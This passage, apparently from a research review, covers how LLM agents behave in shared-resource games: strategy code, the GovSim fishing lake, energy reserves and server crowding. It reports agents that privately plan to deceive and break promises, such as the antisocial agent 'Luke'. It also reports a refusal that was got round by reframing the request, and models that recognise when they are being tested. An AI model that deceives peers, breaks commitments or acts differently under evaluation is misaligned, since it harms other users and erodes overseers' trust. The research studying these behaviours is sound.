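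5. They run the programs against one another.

The model describes its strategy in words before writing it as code, so it chooses the strategy before dealing with programming details. Each program can then play any number of games with almost no computation, which makes groups of hundreds feasible.

They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. Two of the games were the public goods game and the common-pool game described earlier. The third was the collective-risk game, a simpler relative of the one Domingos and colleagues used, in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough members pay for prevention. In the version here, the threshold is half the group and applies separately in each round:

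payoff = 2 if at least half the group contributes (otherwise 0), plus 1 for an agent that keeps its unit.

With four agents, the total is highest when exactly two contribute. The contributors then get 2 each and the others get 3 each, for a total of 10. If all four contribute, the total is only 8, because two of the contributions were unnecessary. If one contributes, the total is 3, which is worse than the 4 they get if nobody does. An agent gains by contributing only if its unit is the one that reaches the threshold, and agents that cannot communicate cannot agree on who should contribute.

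### What the strategies did

To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues recorded how each one responded to every possible sequence of behavior by three others over seven rounds. This applies the strategy method to a program. They call a program's 5,461 responses its behavioral fingerprint. Some programs make random choices, so the researchers ran each sequence 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. The table gives the average cooperation rate under each attitude.

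| Model | Public goods: collective / selfish | Collective risk: collective / selfish | Common pool: collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models followed the instruction but interpreted it differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy resembled a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that requires only one of them to have cooperated. The percentages are not forecasts of how a real group would behave. Three quarters of the 5,461 situations fall in the final round, when nearly all selfish strategies defect, so the selfish figures understate how much those strategies cooperate in earlier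 rounds.

The choice of adjective also mattered. In the common-pool game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish set than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". An owner who asks for a collective strategy may expect restraint and get something close to the opposite, so a coordinator needs to know the exact instruction, not just the attitude behind it.

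The next test mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, welfare under Claude and GPT collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. One of GPT's programs shows how this can happen. It cooperates in the first round and afterward only if at least half the group, itself included, cooperated in the round before. In a group of 32 copies of this program and 32 agents that always defect, the copies cooperate to the end, and welfare efficiency is 0.50. If a defector replaces one copy, the remaining 31 stop cooperating after the first round and never start again, and efficiency falls to 0.02. The actual sets contain many different programs, so the fall is less abrupt, but the cause is similar.

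Gemini did much better in the public goods game, even in groups made up entirely of selfish strategies, because many more of its selfish strategies begin by cooperating. But the program closest to the average of those selfish strategies defects in the first round and would never cooperate in a group of its own copies. A coordinator that studied only one typical strategy per model would therefore get this case wrong.

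No model did best in every game. In the collective-risk game, high welfare required about 40% of agents to be collective with Claude, 45% with GPT and 50% with Gemini. Larger shares reduced welfare because too many agents contributed to prevention. In the common-pool game, Gemini did well in every mixture when groups had four members, but even fully collective groups of 64 reached only about 50% efficiency. Claude and GPT kept efficiency high in fully collective groups of every size.

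The last test simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who could copy one another. In every generation, the users played in random groups until each had taken part in four games. Each user then compared results with one other user chosen at random and adopted that user's model and attitude with the probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap)),

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other user did better by 0.1, the chance of copying was 52.5%, and if it did worse by the same amount, 47.5%. The pressure to choose higher-earning agents was thus quite mild. Users also switched model or attitude at random on rare occasions. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs.

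| Game | Groups of 4: welfare efficiency | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare efficiency | Groups of 64: collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is a complete failure, not a partial success. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, because the worst total in that game occurs when the group is one contributor short of the threshold.

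Willis and colleagues think that small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective users, who earn a lot and get copied. If 40% of users are collective, this happens in about one in 40 random groups of four, and practically never in a group of 64. But incentives also change with group size, because a contributor to the public goods game gets back a much smaller share of what it puts in when the group is large. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A coordinator could address the first by dividing users into small groups, but this would help less if the second is the main cause and the smaller groups don't change what each agent gains from restraint.

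Good welfare did not always depend on a high share of collective users. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with selfish strategies. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to payoffs, the share of collective users fell to 12%, but welfare rose slightly to 94%, because Gemini's selfish strategies do little damage in groups of that size. Large groups did badly at every strength of imitation the researchers tried.

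Earlier work on pairs of agents gave more encouraging results. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. They then simulated populations of 12 in which strategies that earned more tended to replace the others. Starting from equal numbers of each kind, the population became entirely aggressive in 4–19% of runs, compared with 33% if payoffs had made no difference. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated this with four newer models and got 2–27%, or 14–40% when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident. Accidental defections look the same as deliberate ones, which makes retaliation a less reliable deterrent.

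GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both lines of work, with sharply different results. In Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs, its aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 per round against cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies earned 3 each, so aggression usually died out. In the public goods game with groups of 64, users with its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population. The prompts differed, but the structure of the games is a plausible explanation. In a pair, the other player can respond directly to a defection, so persistent defection reduces the defector's earnings. In a large anonymous group, withdrawing cooperation mostly hurts others who were cooperating. Tests on pairs of agents can therefore be badly misleading about a service with thousands of users.

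All three models in the group experiments are small, inexpensive versions from their model families, and they ran at low reasoning effort to save money. This might have made the selfish strategies less effective than they could be. In the 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues found that asking a model to criticize and rewrite its plan improved the aggressive strategies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same step raised the share of runs that ended in an aggressive population from 2% to 23%. The imitation test also leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs, and communication between agents, which might let them agree on limits. Willis and colleagues therefore present the test as a way to find out where payoffs push a population, not as a forecast of how quickly real users would get there.

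### Agents that read or simulate each other

So far, agents have shared their strategies only with an experimenter or coordinator. If they can also see each other's strategies, cooperation can become stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is otherwise the only equilibrium. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it is identical to its own. If both submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each, using the payoffs from the first section. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by changing only its own program, and the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004.

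The identical-text rule is fragile, since two programs with the same logic but different variable names would defect against each other. A program could run the other's code to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. Researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove something about the other's behavior, or if the two are similar enough. LLMs are another option because they can read code and judge what it does without needing an exact match.

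Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names and comments removed, and 84% with all other names scrambled too, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Programs that make random choices were harder to judge. An error rate of one in eight is still high for such an easy opponent, and the test doesn't show whether a model would notice a program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh.

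Agents based on the model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs for two-player games and revised them nine times, with access to the opponent's previous program each time. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff. Cooperative agents also had to avoid deception and exploitation, while deceptive agents could deceive the opponent through the code itself. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. A simulation then tested which kind of agent would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers took over. Making the code visible therefore did not ensure cooperation. After the first version, the programs examined the opponent's code during play much less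 and reacted mainly to the history of moves.

The effort of reading or testing another agent's code can itself prevent full trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes a case in which Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company earn $25,000 each. If it is not, the company takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without a way to check, Alice expects fraud and declines. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test environment and see what it would do, and the AI cannot tell that it is being tested.

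In the resulting equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the test five times out of six. If she trusts without testing, she expects 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars. If she tests, she avoids the loss but pays a fee of 7, so she expects 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. The company earns 25 by being honest, and cheating gives it a one-in-six chance of 150, which also averages 25. Both sides are much better off than if Alice walks away, although her walking away is still a possible equilibrium.

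If the test costs $1,000, Alice still runs it five times out of six, but the company cheats only 1% of the time. A cheaper test thus makes the company more honest without making Alice test more often. If the test costs more than $20,000, it isn't worth running. A coordinator that provides a cheap, standard test for agents could therefore make owners' agents more trustworthy even if few more people use it.

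Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both sides better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the party being simulated. It helps only the simulating party in games of pure conflict, and in some other games it helps only the simulated party, because a visible strategy works as a commitment. This happens in the common-pool game with fixed plans, where an owner could publish a program that always uses the resource heavily. If two of the other three agents hold back, the third would do better by holding back too once it had read the program, which leaves the owner who published it with the advantage. Simulation can also hurt both sides if their cooperation depends on one of them keeping something private.

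Publishing cooperative strategies has a similar risk. Anyone who reads the GPT program described above learns that a group of 64 copies will tolerate 32 free-riders. A coordinator can avoid this by collecting strategies in confidence and publishing only the results of its tests, but then the agents can't base their cooperation on each other's code. Openness among agents seems to help most when they mainly need reassurance and least when they are competing for the same advantage.

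### Words, code or a questionnaire

A questionnaire is the easiest of the three to compare across agents, and owners can complete it without revealing how their agents work. The coordinator can ask, for example, how many requests an agent will send when the service is at 50%, 80% or 95% of capacity. But the coordinator learns little from the answers about how the agent behaves after a sudden jump from 50% to 95%, or after other agents have broken a limit twice. The coordinator must think of the important situations in advance, and an agent can behave well in those situations but badly in others.

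A plan in words can cover situations that nobody asked about, and its owner can read it and object. But ordinary words leave room for very different behavior. "Cooperate while half the group does" could refer to half of all members or half of the others. In a group of four where only the agent and one other member cooperated, the agent would keep cooperating only under the first reading. Descriptions also depend on how the request is framed. While preparing their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy about academic researchers sharing their findings, but wrote one after they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

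Code removes these ambiguities, and a coordinator can run it in thousands of situations before the agent uses the real resource. The coordinator has to run it in isolation because a submitted program could be unsafe. Code doesn't show whether a harmful response was intended or was a mistake in translating the plan, which is a good reason to ask for the plan as well. If the two disagree, the coordinator can raise the difference with the owner before deployment. Owners may also refuse to submit code that contains their spending limits or business methods.

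A fixed program may be a poor description of an agent that calls an LLM for every decision and reads new messages as it goes. The agent can write a program on request, but the procedure doesn't force it to follow that program later. The coordinator can either require the agent to act through the submitted program, in which case the agent loses some flexibility, or treat the program as a prediction and check it against what the agent does.

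## Testing agents in simulated shared-resource problems

A coordinator can study agents that call an LLM for every decision by letting them use a simulated resource and recording what happens. This test also covers what the agents say to each other and whether they keep their promises, which a test of strategies written as code does not.

### Five agents and a lake

Several recent tests build on GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each has instructions to maximize its own long-term income from fishing. A month goes as follows:

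1. Every agent privately chooses its catch, without seeing what the others choose.
2. The agents learn what each of them caught and discuss what to do next.
3. The remaining fish double, but the lake never holds more than 100 tons.

The game lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which counts as a collapse. Agents keep private notes and plans, so an experimenter can compare what an agent planned with what it told the others.

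Let *S* be the stock at the start of a month and *C* the total catch. The next month's stock is 2(*S* − *C*), up to a maximum of 100 tons. The stock therefore stays the same if the agents catch half of it. A full lake supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year.

The effects of small excesses grow quickly. If four agents take 10 tons each month and the fifth takes 12, the stock goes from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and 40, and in the fifth month there are not enough fish for everyone's usual catch. Limiting each agent to one tenth of the current stock is much safer than a fixed limit of 10 tons, because the limit falls when the stock does.

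In a group this small, overfishing often doesn't benefit even the agent that does it. If all five agents take a tenth of the stock every month, each catches 120 tons over 12 months. If one of them takes a fifth instead, the stock shrinks by 20% a month and that agent catches only about 90 tons. A selfish agent that knew when the game would end would do better to take a tenth for 11 months and 60 tons in the last, for a total of 170. An early collapse is therefore poor evidence that an agent is pursuing its own interests skillfully.

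In a larger group, however, an agent can gain by taking more than its sustainable share. With ten agents, that share is a twentieth of the stock, worth 60 tons over the year. An agent that takes a tenth harvests about 72 tons, because more of the damage falls on others.

### What models did with the lake

In the 2024 experiments, most models failed to sustain the lake's fish stock, and even the best one sustained it for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when they couldn't talk. They did better when the prompt included how much each agent could catch before the stock would shrink. The agents could have calculated this number themselves, so the improvement suggests that many of them hadn't.

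Some newer models do much better. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran the fishing game with Qwen3-32B, an open model, after brief extra training to make it return answers in the right format. All five groups reached month 12. But half of the runs with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model of the same size, ended in collapse.

A later Qwen model struggled when the agents couldn't discuss their plans. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games in each of three scenarios with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With an ordinary prompt to reason about the situation and act, groups lasted on average 47% of the 12 months in the fishing scenario, 21% in the pasture scenario and 12% in the pollution scenario. The arithmetic is essentially the same in all three, so the story around a resource can apparently affect the outcome a great deal.

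A different prompt raised these figures to 99%, 72% and 85%. It has each agent first work out whether the agents already have separate parts of the resource, and whether they need to divide it. When Yuan and colleagues removed the first of these steps, average survival fell from 85% to 58%, because agents divided the whole stock instead of the amount that would grow back. For example, five agents could agree to divide a full lake equally, but taking 20 tons each would empty it.

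Survival alone can make a poor result look good. A group that lets the lake fall to 40 tons and then takes 20 tons a month will survive indefinitely, but it catches less than half of what a full lake would have supported. In the pasture scenario, the prompt with 72% survival produced a total harvest of about 254 units, while another prompt with 50% survival produced about 257.

### One agent that breaks its promises

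Kumar and colleagues also tested how much one agent can change a group's result. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum posts about the people who use AI assistants. Most users in the "prosocial" set of documents wanted to help others, while most in the "antisocial" set wanted to exploit them. The reference agents in the table did not have this training.

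| Group of five | Runs that reached month 12 | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Four reference, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four reference, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

The antisocial agent took 23 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes from that month contained a plan to mislead the others. After it made a promise, its next catch was larger than promised in 82% of months.

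In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke caught 30 tons of fish in the first month, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to deceive the others by taking 12, reasoning that it could explain away such a small excess. Even the agreed limit was too high, because the 60 tons left in the lake could support a catch of only 6 tons per agent. The other four agents must have cut back to roughly that amount for the lake to last as long as it did. Luke was also bad at pursuing its own income, catching about 69 tons by the time the lake collapsed in the fourth month when it could have caught 120 by holding back all year.

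One prosocial agent among four reference agents did almost no harm, but groups of only prosocial agents failed in 9 of 15 runs. This matters to a coordinator because prosocial intentions were apparently not enough to prevent failure, although the training itself may have weakened the models. Some of them occasionally wrote a document when they should have made a move, and the extra format training didn't fully fix this.

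Because the researchers deliberately produced the antisocial agent, the experiment can't show how common such agents will be among real owners. The agent's behavior also seems to have a fairly specific cause. When the replacement agent had instead read documents about misbehaving AI systems, 5 of 15 groups survived, and the agent rarely planned to deceive anyone.

### Overuse without a broken agreement

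A shared resource can also run out when no agent has promised anything. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users with a shared energy reserve. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 to spare from the day, so together they were 11 kWh short. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. In each round it regrew by

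*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60),

where *S* is the amount in the reserve and *r* is the speed of regrowth. This is highest when the reserve is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only *r*, so that the most the reserve could regrow in a round was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

The agents were instructed to keep their own electricity supply going. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. They could save energy by switching off flexible equipment or adding some of their daytime surplus to the reserve.

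The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, counting any round above that level as zero. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The calculation allows for wear, which reduces how much the reserve can hold. Each value is an average of ten runs.

| Most the reserve can regrow (shortfall: 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
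|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In the hardest condition, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. Yet together the agents were short by only 1.83 kWh a round, less than half a kWh each. If they had drawn the full 11 kWh every night, the reserve would have run out in the tenth round, ignoring wear. It lasted 14 to 20 rounds on average, depending on the model, so the agents seem to have held back somewhat, but not enough to sustain the reserve.

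To find out whether depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated how a planner would maximize total service for all four users. The planner kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. The researchers also calculated what four self-interested users would do, which depends on how much they value the future. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before it, service ten rounds away is worth 60% of service now, and self-interested users preserve the reserve. At 90%, service ten rounds away is worth 35%, and they deplete the reserve about as badly as the models did, with values of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions.

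Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The agents behaved as if they cared little about later rounds, but they might have planned badly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The benchmark calculations also consider only users that contribute, save and draw energy in fixed fractions. Asking the models to reason harder reduced Gemini's value from 0.46 to 0.10 in the hardest condition but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok, so poor reasoning is a more convincing explanation for Gemini than for the others.

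### When agents choose alike and leave capacity unused

Agents can also waste a resource by using too little of it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers over four rounds. Server A was down for two rounds and could then complete six jobs a round. Server B could complete two a round throughout. The shared status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

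The agents first had to discover that A could recover. In a controlled test, the researchers had all agents use B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 choose. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions unless the prompt explained that it could recover. With that explanation and a short status report, only about 1% of agents tried A. When the status report was more detailed, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents did.

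Another test started with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. Every agent saw a record of a job that A had just completed. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. If all nine chose A, they would complete six and leave B idle. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 almost matched this second outcome, completing 6.0 jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many agents to B and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the average would have been 7.4.

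The agents received identical prompts and couldn't see one another's choices, so whatever made one prefer A made them all prefer it. Selfishness can't explain why they all chose A. Each agent was told to complete its own job, and if the other eight go to A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents initially didn't know that nine jobs remained, but telling Haiku this made no difference.

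Ezaki and colleagues improved the results for two of the models, Sol and Gemini, by adding a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When agents in a group had different numbers, both models completed 7.25 jobs. When all nine agents had the same number, Sol completed 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. The proportion of agents that chose A was almost the same either way, so the improvement came from how the choices were spread among groups. Haiku and Luna hardly responded to the numbers, though Haiku did spread out when the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and everyone else to use A.

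Differences between agents make it easier for them to split up but harder to converge on the same target. Yuan and colleagues gave two agents eight targets and ten steps. When only one agent could take each target, agents using ordinary reasoning succeeded in 41% of games. Showing the second agent the list of targets in reverse order raised this to 95%. When both agents had to choose the same target at the same time, reversing the list lowered success from 97% to zero.

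Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. In the server test, sending all the agents to A wasted none when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round. A coordinator could therefore extend a deadline instead of changing the agents.

### Scarcity and more sophisticated agents

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested how crowding depends on scarcity. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted how many agents would try next, and code turned that prediction into the agent's probability of trying. An agent gained a point if it tried and there was room, or if it stayed away and there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

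The simplest agents tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven. More sophisticated versions added different models, learning by trial and error, and grouping with similar agents. The random agents caused the least overload when there was room for three or fewer of the seven agents, but diverse agents that learned did best when there was room for four or more. "Intelligence" in the title thus refers mainly to diversity, learning and grouping, not to more capable models. Johnson also mentions a test by other researchers in which larger commercial models did worse, but gives no figures.

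Learning caused problems when capacity was scarce because it led agents to act in blocs. Four agents acting at random may all try to use the resource at once, but four that have learned the same habit will almost certainly all try whenever one does. Letting agents form groups limited the size of these blocs. In a version with 15 agents, this reduced the overload rate by 12 percentage points when the resource had room for 40% of them. When it had room for 67%, forming groups increased the rate by 9 points, because the blocs left capacity unused in some rounds and still overloaded the resource in others.

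The comparison somewhat favors the random agents, because the code gives them exactly the right average rate of use. Even so, they would overload a resource with room for two in about a third of rounds. Agents also score points for staying away, so a group can score well while getting little use out of the resource. With room for one agent, the best group won in 84% of rounds while the resource was overloaded in 92%, so most of those wins came from staying away.

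Johnson suggests using identical, cheap software when seven electric cars share two chargers, and diverse models that learn when they share five. Such small models are limited evidence for this advice, but the fact that it reverses is a good reason to test agents at more than one level of scarcity.

### Telling selfishness, misjudgement and miscoordination apart

These experiments disagree partly because their instructions differ. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, varied only the priority of two goals. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests totalled more than 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/total)². If all five request 4, each gets 4. If one requests 8 and the others still request 4, it gets 5.6 and they get 2.8 each. If all five request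 8, each gets 2.

Requesting 8 is the best choice in any single round, whatever the others do, so this game tests selfishness more directly than the lake does. Agents wasted less capacity when the prompt put avoiding overload first, or gave the two goals equal weight, than when it put the agent's own performance first, but no version eliminated the waste. Each version had only three repetitions of five rounds, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

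Communication also varies between the experiments, but other factors usually vary with it. Qwen groups that could talk did much better at fishing than those that couldn't, but the two experiments used different Qwen models and prompts. The comparison within the 2024 experiments is better evidence that talking helps. Discussion can't be a complete solution, though, since Luke used it to make false promises.

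A collapse can have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies. The table gives a test for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | The agent gains by taking more and accepts the cost to others | Tell every agent to maximize the group's total. The result should improve. |
| Misjudgement | The agent doesn't work out how much will grow back | Let one copy of the model choose all five catches. The resource should still collapse. |
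| Miscoordination | The agents know the limit but don't settle who takes what | Give each agent a share of the sustainable catch. The result should improve. |

The second test is the best one to start with. When one copy controls every catch, it has nobody to exploit or coordinate with, so a collapse must come from misjudgement. The coordinator can then run five separate agents with a common goal, and any additional failures suggest miscoordination. Finally, the coordinator can tell each agent to maximize its own income, and failures that appear only then suggest selfishness.

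Suppose the lake survives in 95% of runs when one copy controls it, 70% when five agents share a common goal, and 40% when each of the five pursues its own income. Misjudgement accounts for about 5 percentage points of failure, miscoordination for 25 and selfishness for 30. These figures are approximate because the causes interact. For example, an agent that understands the lake perfectly may still misjudge what the other four will do to it.

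Assigning shares needs care for the same reason. If the coordinator tells each agent to take 10 tons, it supplies the sustainable limit as well as dividing the catch, so it may also correct misjudgement. Telling agents only the limit in one set of runs and assigning shares in another would show which of the two helped.

The server experiment identifies miscoordination most clearly, because each agent would have benefited from going to the idle server. The energy experiment comes close to separating selfishness from misjudgement, but its planner is an optimization program. The experiment did not test whether GPT, Gemini or Grok could manage the whole reserve.

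An agent's private notes can help explain individual cases. For example, they can help distinguish an agent that correctly calculates a limit of 6 tons and then plans to take 12 from one that never calculates a limit. Notes are weaker evidence than a change in behavior between two versions of a test, because an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

### A protocol for coordinators

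A coordinator can combine these tests in a fairly small program:

1. Reproduce the real resource as closely as possible, including its capacity, how it recovers, what agents can see and how old that information is. Use the instructions owners are likely to give, in several wordings.
2. Run each model alone in control of the resource, then in groups with a common goal, then in groups where each agent serves its own owner.
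3. Test groups of identical agents, then replace one agent at a time, then use the mixture of models expected on the real service.
4. Set demand below, at, and 10% and 20% above what the resource can sustain. The energy experiment would have found nothing wrong if it had stopped at the second level.
5. Repeat the test with larger groups, because the gain from overuse and the amount of crowding can both change.
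6. Treat each run as one observation, however many agents it contains, since they all affect the same resource. Five successes in five runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of 45%. With 15 successes in 15 runs the limit is 18%, and getting it down to 5% takes 59.
7. Repeat some conditions on another day. In separate batches of the same server test, the share of Luna agents that chose server A without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52%.
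8. Report survival, total use and each agent's share, with the range across runs as well as the average.

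## Checking that the strategy learned is the strategy deployed

Declarations, submitted code and simulation results all describe an agent before it uses the real resource. Its behavior can differ once it does, for four reasons. The agent may not do what it declared, it may have behaved well in testing only because it recognized the test, its owner may have changed its model or instructions, or it may meet a situation that the test left out. A coordinator that sees only that use is higher than expected can't tell which of these has happened.

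### Saying one thing and doing another

In the log, this problem appears as a mismatch between what an agent declares and what it then does. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to LLMs, comparing a model's stated general principles with its decisions in concrete situations.

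The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting rankings with rankings based on the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from each pair, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2 (1 would mean the same order). When it could also answer "equal" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few clear choices. A coordinator should therefore let agents answer "it depends", and ask what it depends on. It can also make agents carry out what they choose, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does with 20 models.

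Models also break specific promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios across six one-round games. Most models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers assigned the promises and covered every possible combination, including some that were bad for everyone.

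In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents in groups of five wrote private plans, announced an action and then acted, for ten rounds. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements 10% of the time in a fishing game, but 99% of the time in a game about visiting a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the group go. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62%. An agent's honesty in one game is therefore poor evidence of its honesty in another. Where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans already included the deviation in more than 90% of cases.

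A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In another of the games, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. Llama and GPT-5.2 agents both broke their announcements at least 96% of the time. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents did the opposite and earned 2.00.

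Not every mismatch is a lie. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do things they have no means of doing. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions can't reliably keep a promise about next week. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood the options. A penalty would do little to fix either problem.

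### False declarations in a sustainability game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested declarations in a larger group of 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini. The agents shared a biosphere and could also attack one another. Each managed polluting industry, green industry and weapons. Polluting industry used up the biosphere, as did weapons that an agent's green industry didn't offset. The game lasted up to 40 turns, and everyone lost if the biosphere ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

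In the main experiments, each agent could see the holdings of its roughly five neighbors. When declarations were enabled, it could also tell them whom it would attack next turn, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did. When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of declarations were false. When it said that lying was allowed, 65% were. Much of the increase came from cases where an agent named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Most other false declarations were threats that the agent didn't carry out. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4–2% of all declarations, but we can't infer from this what share of their peaceful promises they broke.

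The 44% is best read as an upper limit on deliberate lying, because agents made their declarations one turn in advance and could change their minds when their neighbors' holdings changed. Bhandary and colleagues did not check the declarations against private plans. The declarations also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a single run can supply up to 800 of them. The study used only one model and came out of a five-day workshop.

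False declarations weren't associated with overuse, either. Groups that were allowed to lie kept more of the biosphere than groups that weren't, 46% compared with 40% when agents had no record of their neighbors' past honesty. A coordinator should therefore measure honesty and resource use separately.

### Recognizing a test

The earlier example of an AI that manages savings assumed that the AI couldn't tell it was being tested, but many models can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where the score is how often a model, given one record of each kind, rates the test as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

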